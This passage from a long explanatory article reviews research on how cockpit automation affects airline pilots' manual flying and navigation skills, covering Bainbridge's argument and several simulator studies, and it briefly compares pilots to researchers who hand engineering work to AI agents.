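# Loss of manual flying skill under cockpit automation, and what it implies for researchers who delegate engineering to AI agents

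## What cockpit automation took over and why skill was expected to fade

Modern airliners have systems that steer the aircraft, set its engine power, follow a stored route and alert the crew to failures. Pilots switch most of them on soon after takeoff and leave them on until shortly before landing. For most of the flight, pilots supervise these systems, and they fly manually (controlling the aircraft's path by hand, with the autopilot off) only at the beginning and the end.

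Psychologists and regulators have worried for more than forty years that pilots who rely on automation will lose the ability to fly without it. *Flight-deck automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) listed loss of proficiency among the drawbacks of automation, along with equipment failures, setup errors and alarms that crews ignore. The same worry now applies to machine-learning researchers who hand coding, debugging and experiments to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work with little human input. The aviation industry has had decades to check whether the worry is justified, and the answer depends a lot on the skill.

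### What happens on a normal flight

*Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a role for each of the two pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilot flying keeps that role and its responsibility even while the autopilot is moving the controls.

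A pilot flying without automation does two kinds of work at once. The first is to continually scan the basic instruments (attitude, airspeed, altitude, heading) and move the controls and thrust levers to correct any deviations. This hand-eye skill becomes largely automatic with practice. The second is to keep track of where the aircraft is, decide which turn or descent comes next, work out time and fuel, and notice when an instrument has failed. This cognitive skill takes deliberate thought even from an expert.

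Five systems took over most of this:

- The autopilot moves the flight controls to hold a heading, an altitude or a path.
- The autothrottle sets engine power to hold a speed.
- The flight director works out which control inputs would keep the aircraft on its path and displays them. A pilot who flies by hand with the flight director on only has to follow its cues.
- The flight management computer stores the whole route, does the distance, time and fuel calculations, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from point to point.
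- The failure-alerting system checks the aircraft's other systems, identifies many kinds of fault and displays a recommended response.

The autopilot and autothrottle took over hand-eye work, while the flight management computer and the alerting system took over cognitive work. The flight director falls in between, since the pilot still moves the controls but no longer has to work out from the instruments how to move them.

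Pilots can combine these systems in various ways. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016), in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's watchdog, distinguished four levels:

| Level | Work the systems do | Work the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | Follow the programmed route and hold speed | Program the route beforehand, then monitor |
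| Tactical auto-flight | Hold the selected heading, speed and altitude | Select each heading, speed and altitude on a control panel, and monitor |
| Manual | Work out control inputs (flight director) and set power (autothrottle) | Move the flight controls |
| Full manual | None | Everything |

According to the audit, pilots mainly use the manual level for takeoff, initial departure and landing. Its examples for the full manual level, which gives pilots the least help, are emergencies: avoiding a collision and recovering from a stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle).

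Raw-data flying is manual flying from the basic instruments alone, without the flight director. A pilot can switch off the autopilot and the flight director while the flight management computer still draws the route on a map display. Practising that way gives the pilot plenty of hand-eye work but very little navigation. Studies of "manual flying" therefore test different skills depending on which systems the experimenters left on.

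On a typical flight, the crew load or type in the route before departure, and the pilot flying takes off by hand. US rules bar the autopilot during the first 500 feet of the climb unless the FAA has approved a lower height. Above 29,000 feet, airlines require the autopilot because aircraft there may pass with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Many arrivals follow precise satellite-based paths that crews fly with the automation on, and the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 such procedures by the time of the audit. The pilot usually lands by hand. Pilots therefore have limited freedom to fly by hand more often, even if they want the practice.

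The FAA has estimated that automation is used for 90% of flight time. People often repeat that figure, but the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots fly by hand.

The pilot still has to program the systems, monitor them and take over from them. Monitoring means following what the automation is doing closely enough to notice when it is wrong. The pilot watches the flight path and the automation's current mode, and cross-checks the other pilot's actions. For example, when the flight management computer calculates a new point at which to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation. A 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The board had chosen accidents that involved the flight crew, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often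 monitoring fails on ordinary flights, but it suggests that watching an aircraft well is a skill in its own right.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known case for expecting skill to fade. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators supervise a continuous industrial process from a control room, but she took some examples from cockpits.

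The argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and so automates everything that engineers know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and, when it can't handle a situation, take over or call somebody more experienced.

Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output goes smoothly to the target, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that disuse erodes the finer parts of this skill, the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the controls like a novice. Operators who have lost this skill also can't easily tell whether a strange response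 comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

Taking over also requires diagnosis. Bainbridge saw problems both in retrieving the necessary knowledge, which people do well if they use it often, and in acquiring it, which they do by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching doesn't replace frequent use or direct experience. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

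Operators also need knowledge of the current situation, which takes time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has not had that time and has to act on minimal information.

One might hope that the operator could at least do the watching. Bainbridge thought this was where the design asked for something close to impossible, for two reasons:

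- Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms then have to do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.
- Engineers install a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The person then has no way to check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it isn't clear why it should be adequate for approving them.

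Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. Plants can sometimes avoid the problem by shutting down automatically. Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that can't.

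The evidence behind these steps is uneven. The half-hour limit rests on Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, but Bainbridge cited no study for the most important claim for pilots, that manual skill deteriorates through disuse. Some of the cockpit research Bainbridge cited is more favourable to automation. In a 1981 experiment, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think.

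*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained. That is a judgement about how systems are still designed, not a measurement of anyone's skill.

### Four months without practice

Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer measured which flying skills fade before Bainbridge's paper appeared. They first reported their experiment in 1960 and published it in a journal in 1971. The subjects were 26 male undergraduates at the University of Illinois, according to the detailed account in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, which Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) prepared for NASA. Retellings sometimes wrongly describe them as pilots who trained to proficiency and then stopped flying.

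The students had four hours of classroom teaching. Then they flew the same 50-minute instrument mission once a day in a Link trainer, a ground-based simulator, with the view outside covered. One group flew it five times and the other ten times. After about 121 days without practice, both groups flew it again.

The experimenters scored two things. For control of the aircraft (the literature calls this "tracking"), they recorded every ten seconds how far altitude, airspeed, bank and heading were from the correct values. For procedures, they marked steps right or wrong, and they expressed the loss as the increase in errors divided by the number of possible errors:

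$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \frac{\text{errors on first flight after the gap} - \text{errors on last training flight}}{\text{possible errors}}$$

On this measure the five-session group lost 20.1% and the ten-session group 16.5%, or roughly one additional error for every five or six chances to make one. Losses were largest (28.2% and 20.9%) in procedures the students performed when they did not also have to control the aircraft, followed by emergency procedures (20.0% and 16.7%). They were smallest (10.2% and 11.1%) in procedures performed during normal control of the aircraft.

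Control of the aircraft suffered much less. The five-session group got measurably worse at holding altitude, bank and airspeed, and the ten-session group only at holding airspeed. The experimenters judged that none of these losses was large enough to matter in operation. Both groups were back at their old level within two to four flights. (That's a quick recovery for students who had trained for ten sessions. For those who had trained for five, it could mean repeating most of the course.)

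Airline pilots differ from these students in ways that could affect how far the result carries over. Even the ten-session group had only a little over eight hours in the trainer, far less than pilots accumulate over a career. The retention literature gives a fairly clear reason to expect pilots to do better, since Gardlin and Sitterley concluded that the level a person reaches by the end of training is the main predictor of performance after a given gap. On the other hand, automation has been part of airline flying for decades, much longer than the students' four-month gap. The type of disuse also differs, because the students stopped entirely, whereas airline pilots still take off and land by hand and watch the systems do the rest.

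Other experiments mostly found that skills fade in the same order, but at different speeds. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes simulated space missions in which procedural skill had degraded strongly after one month without practice. Continuous control degraded only moderately until three months, and the loss peaked at about four. So hand-eye skill also fades, but later. In laboratory tracking tasks, the results after two years range from no noticeable loss to a significant one.

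A few of the studies in the same review did test military aviators. Fifteen naval aviators flew simulated carrier landings, and those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those in current practice. A second year away made no further difference. A 1967 comparison of 176 military pilots is closer to the airline case because it studied reduced practice rather than a complete stop. Pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency had more deficiencies than pilots with regular flying duties, especially in tasks that required them to process information quickly while moving the controls. Those who had been on the reduced schedule for two years or more did worse still.

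Gardlin and Sitterley rejected the idea that procedural and continuous tasks are distinct kinds with separate laws of forgetting. This complicates the usual summary, that manual skill lasts and cognitive skill fades. The procedures in these experiments tended to have less internal organisation than the continuous tasks, and nobody had matched the two types for difficulty. A drifting needle shows the pilot, moment by moment, which correction to make, whereas one step of a checklist may give no hint of the next. On this reading, skill at a cognitive task with a lot of structure and feedback might last quite well, while skill at a poorly organised manual task might not.

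### What the two lines of work predict

Bainbridge expected unused cognitive skill to fade, and the retention experiments support that expectation. Bainbridge also expected manual control to deteriorate, but Mengelkoch and colleagues found it mostly intact. Part of this apparent disagreement may arise because they considered different aspects of control. Bainbridge was writing about how far and when an operator moves a control. Mengelkoch and colleagues scored whether the aircraft stayed near its altitude and speed, and a pilot can hold an altitude even with rough, late corrections. In a 1965 tracking study that Gardlin and Sitterley reviewed, timing declined proportionally much more than spatial accuracy.

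Put together, the argument and the experiments yield several predictions that researchers could test on working airline pilots:

- Pilots who once learned instrument scanning and control well should keep most of that skill through years of automated flying. Losses should appear in the timing and smoothness of their control movements before they appear as missed altitudes.
- Navigating without the flight management computer, and recognising a failure without an alert, should suffer more. How much more depends on whether monitoring works as practice. A pilot who keeps checking the computer's arithmetic is still doing arithmetic.
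- If frequency of use is what counts, then recency (how much a pilot has practised in the last weeks) should predict performance better than career experience does. If the thoroughness of the original learning counts most, it should be the other way round.
- Pilots who started out on automated aircraft should do worse without the systems than pilots who converted to them from older types.
- Attention should wander more as more of the automation is on.

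Later simulator experiments tested several of these, and in some of them pilots also reported what they were thinking about as they flew.

### Three explanations of a poor performance

Poor flying with the automation off does not by itself show that automation eroded the pilot's skill. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes a landing that illustrates this. The crew of an Airbus A321 were returning to East Midlands in England in fairly good weather and chose to fly the approach by hand, with the autopilot and automatic thrust off and the flight director on. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director never prompted them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high. When they noticed, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw instrument data. They had enough distance left to correct the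 error, but the pilot could not stabilise the approach. The speed fell too far, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant contributing factor.

That finding is compatible with three quite different histories.

The pilot may once have been able to fly a steady raw-data approach and lost the ability through disuse, which is called skill decay. Showing this requires evidence that the pilot had mastered the skill earlier, ideally a measurement from that time. The speed of relearning is another clue. In the experiments that Gardlin and Sitterley reviewed, people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of practice trials. Someone who never had the skill would presumably need the full training.

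Or the pilot may never have learned the skill, because training and everyday work gave no chance to. In a test, a skill that was never learned looks the same as one that has faded. Bainbridge feared that operators who came after the generation with manual experience would never learn the skill. Refresher practice is a poor remedy for such operators because they have little skill to refresh.

It's also possible that the skill was intact and something kept the pilot from using it. A pilot who hasn't been following the automation takes over without knowing the aircraft's position or energy, and even excellent control skills won't supply that knowledge. Surprise can have a similar effect, and the FAA lists startle among the things that make manual flying a significant challenge in abnormal events. The FAA also warns that many hand-flying exercises in training are so familiar and repetitive that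 they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. A pilot could pass all of those exercises and still fail when they have to do the same task without warning, and more repetition might not help.

More than one of the explanations can be true of the same pilot, and accident reports rarely contain the earlier measurements needed to tell them apart. The FAA states that analyses of operational, accident and incident data point to degradation of manual flying skill as a potential vulnerability. Such data are good evidence that pilots sometimes fly badly by hand, but much weaker evidence that the same pilots used to fly better.

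A researcher who delegates a task to an AI agent keeps roughly the same duties that the autopilot left to the pilot: specifying the task, checking the output and stepping in when the agent fails. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on the automation of office work, applies Bainbridge's argument directly to people who monitor agents in this way. In debates about AI, people usually make the comparison with pilots by briefly recounting the 2009 crash of Air France 447. As AI companies delegate more of their engineering, experienced researchers could lose skills, and newcomers might never acquire them.

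## Simulator tests of hand-flying

Since the 1990s, several researchers have put working airline pilots into simulators, switched off the automation and measured how well they flew. Most of these tests include an approach on the instrument landing system (ILS), which sends out two radio beams from the runway. A cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is left or right of one beam (the localizer) and how far above or below the other (the glideslope). Pilots read both deviations in "dots", the marks on the display's scale. An ILS approach on raw data tests hand-eye skill well but navigation less well, since the display already shows where the path is.

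In 1995, Veillette published one of the first such experiments, which compared airline pilots of two versions of the same jet, one with electromechanical instruments and little automation, the other with electronic displays and a lot of automation. In the simulator, the pilots of the automated version strayed significantly further from the intended path on several measures. But as Ebbatson pointed out, Veillette had no detailed record of how much each pilot had flown by hand, and so had to treat everyone in the automated group as equally out of practice. The pilots in that group varied a lot in how well they flew, and later studies tried to explain that kind of variation.

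### Five manoeuvres on raw data

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported a test of 30 pilots at US airlines, 17 captains and 13 first officers, who had come in for their regular simulator training. They flew five manoeuvres:

- a takeoff
- an engine failure during takeoff, at about the speed where it becomes too late to stop
- an ILS approach
- a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away
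- holding, in which the aircraft flies a racetrack-shaped circuit while it waits

The pilots had no autothrottle, flight director, flight management computer or map. They also had no briefing on the manoeuvres, which makes the test more like a real failure than many training exercises are.

An FAA-certified check pilot graded the flying from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate. A 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, roughly the level of a basic instrument qualification. A 2 meant major deviations, such as a needle at the end of its scale for more than ten seconds.

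The average grade was significantly below 4 on all five manoeuvres. Takeoff had the highest average, at 3.2, and holding the lowest, at just under 2.4. Pilots normally use the basic instruments during takeoff but rarely, if ever, hold on raw data, so this order is consistent with skills fading without use. Holding also requires the most navigation, since the pilot has to time each leg and allow for the wind without a map. Its low grade fits the prediction that navigation suffers more than control, though it's only one manoeuvre.

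Gillen assumed that the pilots had once been able to fly these manoeuvres properly, and their qualifications are some evidence for that. But pilots prepare for a certification test, and these pilots had no chance to prepare for Gillen's test, so part of the shortfall may come from the lack of warning.

Gillen also asked the pilots about their skills. About 79% agreed that they often practised basic instrument flying, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. If they did so with the flight director on, they got little raw-data practice. About 79% agreed that their instrument skills had declined. Yet all 30 agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an ILS approach and a missed approach on raw data alone.

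The survey answers did not correlate with the grades, and Gillen concluded that the pilots had a false sense of confidence. This seems a bit too strong. Nobody disagreed with the statement about flying on raw data, so the answers varied only between "strongly" and "somewhat" agree, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. The statement also didn't specify a standard, and a pilot who earns a 3 has completed the manoeuvre with small errors and can honestly claim to be able to fly it. Nor did the statement mention holding, which the pilots flew worst. Still, the pilots mostly believed that they practised often and could cope, yet on average they flew below the certification standard, so airlines probably can't find out who needs training by asking pilots.

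### Recent practice against career experience

Ebbatson wanted to know which kind of experience predicts good manual flying. The 66 pilots in the main experiment all flew the Boeing 737 for the same British low-fare airline, so aircraft type can't explain differences between them. They volunteered for an extra half-hour in the simulator right after their annual licence check.

The simulated aircraft had one engine shut down, so it swung to one side unless the pilot held it straight with the rudder. There was a crosswind, and the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle were unavailable. The pilot had to slow down, join the ILS and follow it towards the runway. Cloud still hid the runway at the height where the pilot had to decide whether to land, so the exercise ended with a missed approach.

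An examiner gave each pilot an overall score for manual flying. A score of 3 or more meant that the flying met the airline's desired standard, and 78% of the pilots achieved this. The other 22% scored 1 or 2, which meant that their flying was tolerable but not an example to others. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and agreed in 15 cases on whether the pilot met the standard.

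All of these pilots had just passed a licence check, with several hours of practice in the same simulator. That probably narrowed the range of performance and made the weaker pilots look better than they would have on an ordinary day. In a questionnaire, 77% said that flying a highly automated aircraft had eroded their manual skills, very close to the share who reported a decline in Gillen's sample. Most of them nevertheless flew at the desired standard. A pilot can lose some precision and still meet the standard, so reports of decline are a poor guide to how well pilots now fly.

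Ebbatson measured both how far the aircraft strayed and how the pilot moved the controls, because large aircraft respond too slowly for rough handling to show clearly in their path. Ebbatson used a Fourier transform to split the movements of each control into five frequency bands, from slow to fast, and calculated the power in each. Weaker pilots generally worked the controls harder. On the ILS approach, the pilots whom examiners rated tolerable put 2.5 times as much low-frequency power into the control wheel as the better pilots did.

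The questionnaire also recorded two kinds of manual experience: how many extended manual approaches a pilot had flown in the past month (from none to ten, with an average of three) and how many hours the pilot had spent over a whole career on older aircraft with little automation. Since both might simply reflect how long somebody had been flying, Ebbatson calculated partial correlations, which remove the influence of total flying hours:

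$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the pilot's manual experience of one kind, $y$ is a measure of performance and $z$ is total hours.

Total flying hours had no significant correlation with any measure. Hours on older aircraft correlated with gentler control movements, mostly during the missed approach, but not with more accurate flying. Recent manual approaches correlated with both gentler control movements and steadier airspeed on the ILS (r = −0.44, so recent practice accounts for about 19% of the variation). Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than career experience.

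Later papers cite this result most, but the statistics behind it are weaker than readers of those papers would expect. Ebbatson compared each kind of experience with 74 measures of performance, so three or four correlations for each would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. The thesis lists 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career manual hours. But the p-values show that Ebbatson used one-sided tests for recent practice and two-sided tests for career hours. With two-sided tests for both, there are five significant correlations for recent practice and six for career hours.

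The airspeed result has a two-sided p of about 0.003. That would be significant in a single test, but a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 74 tests requires about 0.0007. Only one correlation meets that threshold. Pilots who had flown more hours on older aircraft over their careers used less rudder power in one frequency band during the missed approach (r = −0.51, p ≈ 0.0003). Ebbatson also didn't test whether recent practice predicted airspeed control significantly better than career hours did, and two correlations don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant.

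Two results suggest that the airspeed finding is not just noise. All 12 correlations with recent practice were negative, whereas chance would tend to produce a mix of signs (though the measures overlap, so these aren't 12 independent confirmations). Examiners also gave higher scores to pilots with steadier airspeed, so the measure captures something they care about. Ebbatson's data make it plausible that recent practice matters more than career experience, but the case for this depends more on later studies.

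### Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers

Ebbatson suggested testing long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a major European airline. They chose the two groups to be as different as possible. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours on average but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. The airline picked pilots at random and rostered them for the experiment as part of their job, so keen hand-fliers couldn't volunteer themselves into the sample. (Two captains fell ill, and volunteers replaced them.)

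The captains flew an Airbus A340 simulator and the first officers an A320. Each pilot came back from a rest break near the end of a flight to Munich and had to abandon the first approach. As the pilot prepared to join the ILS again, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to fly the rest by hand on raw data. Licensing rules allow a deviation of at most one dot from either beam. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) went outside that limit:

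| | Broke a limit | Stayed within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul captains | 7 | 20 |
| Short-haul first officers | 2 | 28 |

The captains' rate is almost four times as high, but nine failures are a small number to draw conclusions from. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two groups were really equally good. In that case the nine pilots who broke a limit would be a random draw from all 57, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them are captains would be

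$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{27}{k}\binom{30}{9-k}}{\binom{57}{9}}$$

This gives 0.0429 for seven captains, 0.0074 for eight and 0.0005 for nine, a total of 0.051. A two-sided test also counts splits in the other direction that are no more likely than the one that occurred, which are zero captains (0.0016) and one captain (0.0176). Adding these brings the total to 0.070, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

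The captains, however, tracked the beam less accurately than the first officers. Their root mean square error, a measure of how far they were from the beam over the whole approach, was 2.5 times that of the first officers on the localizer and 2.3 times on the glideslope (p < 0.001 for both).

These results are compatible because the tracking error uses more of the information than the count does. In the count, a pilot who peaked at 0.9 dots is the same as one who peaked at 0.2, since both stayed inside the limit. The tracking error uses every pilot's actual deviations. If long-haul captains are less precise as a group but most are still well within the limit, a comparison of tracking errors will easily detect the difference, while a count of failures will depend on the few pilots who exceed the limit. This seems to be what happened, since the average captain's largest deviation to the right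 of the localizer was 0.65 dots, against 0.30 for the average first officer.

The odds of breaking a limit were 4.9 times as high for captains, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.9 to 26, so the p of 0.07 also isn't evidence that the groups fail equally often. The experiment showed quite convincingly that the captains flew less precisely, but it left wide uncertainty about how much more often such pilots would fail a check.

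Comparing extreme groups makes the difference look bigger than it would be in a typical mix of pilots. It also means the captains differed from the first officers in age, rank, total experience, time since flight school, aircraft and recent practice.

### Separating fleet from rank

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) dealt with part of this problem by also including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, for a total of 126 pilots. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how closely pilots followed the ILS. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the current type of aircraft. The sample probably includes many of the 57 pilots from the earlier paper, so the two results aren't independent.

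*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the data on these 126 pilots to see how they moved the sidestick, the small lever that controls pitch and roll. Instructors on these Airbus aircraft recommend moving it along one axis at a time because the feedback is clearer. The last column of the table shows the share of time pilots moved it along both axes at once between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach.

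| Group | Pilots | Mean age | Mean flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Both axes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 30% |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 28% |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 46% |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 47% |

Captains and first officers in the same fleet were almost identical on this measure, despite a gap of nearly 8,000 hours in experience.

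The 2018 paper also considered whether long-haul pilots were less precise because they had chosen a less tiring way to fly. Root mean square error (RMSE) combines a steady offset from the beam (the mean error, ME) with variation around that offset (the standard deviation, SD):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{ME}^2 + \text{SD}^2}$$

Some pilots kept correcting, which kept their offset small but made their path vary a lot. Others accepted a small offset and flew a smoother path. On the glideslope, 78% of short-haul pilots mostly kept correcting, compared with 57% of long-haul pilots. The paper suggests that long-haul pilots may have been saving effort because, with less practice, they found the task more demanding. If that were the only reason for the difference, they might still have the skill and just be more willing to accept a small offset.

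But the choice of strategy explains little of the gap. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, long-haul pilots who kept correcting had an average localizer error of 0.24 dots, compared with 0.12 for short-haul pilots who kept correcting and 0.15 for short-haul pilots who let the offset stand.

An error of 0.24 dots is still small compared with the one-dot limit. This may partly explain why *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found airline pilots' scanning and manual control mostly intact.

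It may also explain why Gillen found no difference between widebody pilots, who mostly fly long routes, and narrowbody pilots. Gillen had expected narrowbody pilots to do better because they make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings in a typical 20-hour assignment, while widebody pilots make two. The study was small, with 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots, but an effect as large as the one in the Airbus simulators should still have been visible if the grades were sensitive enough. They probably weren't, since a pilot could double an error of 0.12 dots and get the same grade from the check pilot. Gillen also noted that the widebody pilots had more experience of older aircraft, which could have offset their lack of recent practice. If so, career experience matters more than the European studies suggest.

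### Whether lack of practice is the cause

In the Airbus experiments, the long-haul pilots all flew the A340 and the short-haul pilots all flew the A320. The A340 is more than four times as heavy and flies its final approach about 17 knots faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues argued that the A340's inertia could even help in gusty wind. But the 2018 paper concedes that pilots may not be able to hand-fly them identically, and that aircraft type may account for some of the difference in stick movements. Having both groups fly both simulators would have helped to settle this. For now, the best reply is that Ebbatson found a link between recent practice and hand-flying skill among pilots who all flew the same type.

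Age is a less convincing alternative explanation with four groups to compare. The short-haul captains were on average almost seven years older than the long-haul first officers. Fleet was the strongest predictor, and age and rank had only minor effects. If age were the main cause, rank should have been a stronger predictor than fleet, because captains were about 13 years older than first officers in both fleets.

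Fatigue is harder to rule out. The 2014 experiment took place at night, with three pilots per session. Both groups faced the same conditions, but a 50-year-old captain may cope worse with a late-night landing than a 30-year-old, and some of the long-haul pilots may have arrived with jet lag. The paper reports no measure of tiredness. The groups' simulator training also differed. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated on executive decisions, and the first officers' on manual flying. This is also a difference in recent practice, but it means that the results can't be attributed to everyday landings alone.

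Self-selection may also affect the results. Random sampling stopped pilots from choosing whether to take part in the Airbus experiments, but it didn't decide who flew long-haul in the first place. The problem is more direct in Ebbatson's sample, because pilots partly choose how often to switch the automation off. Those who fly well by hand may do it more because they're good at it, in which case skill would partly cause practice. This is less of a worry for the Airbus pilots, whose number of landings depends mainly on the routes they fly. Ebbatson's study therefore deals with self-selection less well than the Airbus studies, but deals with aircraft type better. Since their results agree, lack of practice is probably a real cause of the gap in skill, although it's hard to say how much of the gap it explains.

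If practice explains the difference, the long-haul pilots probably lost precision they once had. Haslbeck and colleagues describe flying the A320 and then the A340 as successive stages of a pilot's career. The long-haul first officers had flown about 3,700 hours on other types before or alongside the A340, and the captains about 12,000. Many of them presumably once made as many landings a month as the short-haul pilots do now, but nobody measured how well they flew then.

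None of these studies tested the same airline pilots twice. Childs, Spears and Prophet ran a two-year longitudinal programme for the FAA in the early 1980s, but their subjects were private pilots with relatively few hours. Without repeated tests, it's also unclear whether differences in skill reflect recent practice or habits over years, since a long-haul captain who made three landings last month probably made about three in most months for years. The data would look the same whether manual precision fades and returns within weeks or declines slowly over years of little practice. In the first case, a few simulator sessions before a check would restore it; in the second, they might not. An airline could distinguish the two by testing pilots before and after they move to long-haul flying, and by giving a randomly chosen half of them extra manual practice.

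## Simulator tests of navigation, fault diagnosis and monitoring

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* describes an experiment that tested the same pilots on hand-flying and on cognitive skills that an ILS approach doesn't test, namely navigating without a computer and recognising a fault without an alert. Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues recruited 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and tested each in a simulator over about five hours.

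The pilots had 17,844 flying hours on average, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, so a typical pilot had flown roughly 4,800 hours without one. All 16 said their early training had included considerable practice in raw-data flying and radio-beacon navigation. If they navigated poorly, they had therefore probably lost the skill rather than never acquired it, although nobody had tested them earlier in their careers.

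Each pilot did all the flying. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and carried out requests, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions. A colleague acting normally would have caught some of the errors, so the results indicate what individual pilots can do and probably overstate how often a full crew would make errors.

### Hand-flying along a programmed route

To test hand-eye skill, Casner and colleagues left the route in the flight management computer and removed the other automation in steps. The pilots flew an arrival with everything on. They then flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and the same three phases on raw data. Pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale.

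| Phase | Assignment | Errors with flight director | Errors on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Course | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| | Speed | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| | Altitude | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach | Localizer | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| | Glideslope | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| | Speed | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| | Altitude | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach | Course | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| | Speed | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
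| | Altitude | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The paper concludes that scanning and control were mostly intact, though somewhat rusty. Most of the counts support this. Pilots who left the ILS beams noticed quickly and correctly abandoned the approach.

The missed-approach speeds are harder to interpret, because the paper contradicts itself about them. According to its text, speed errors were significantly more likely with the flight director on. The counts in its table point the other way. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 9.0, which matches the counts:

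$$\frac{12/20}{2/30} = 9.0$$

The ratio would be the same size if somebody had swapped the column labels, so it doesn't show which version is right. The table is more plausible. The paper attributes the errors to a busy phase of flight overwhelming pilots' scanning and control, and pilots rely most on scanning when they have no flight director. It also recommends more raw-data practice because following a flight director probably doesn't maintain scanning skill.

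If the table is right, pilots on raw data missed 38% of their assigned speeds in the missed approach. Over all three phases they made 34 errors in 336 assignments, against 19 with the flight director. If the text is right, they made 24 errors on raw data and 29 with the flight director, so switching it off did not visibly increase errors. The table is more plausible, which weakens the claim that hand skills stayed intact.

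The significance test (χ² = 9.94, p < .01) probably overstates the evidence too. A likelihood-ratio test that treats all 64 speed assignments as independent gives exactly that value for these counts. But each pilot contributed four of them, and a pilot who misses one speed may well be more likely to miss the next.

### Navigating without the flight management computer

For the navigation test, the pilots flew an arrival, approach and missed approach using radio beacons on the ground. The pilot tunes a beacon and sets a course, and a needle shows whether the aircraft is left or right of that course. At each point along the route, the pilot has to set up the next leg, which the flight management computer normally does. None of the 16 pilots said they practised this kind of navigation even sometimes.

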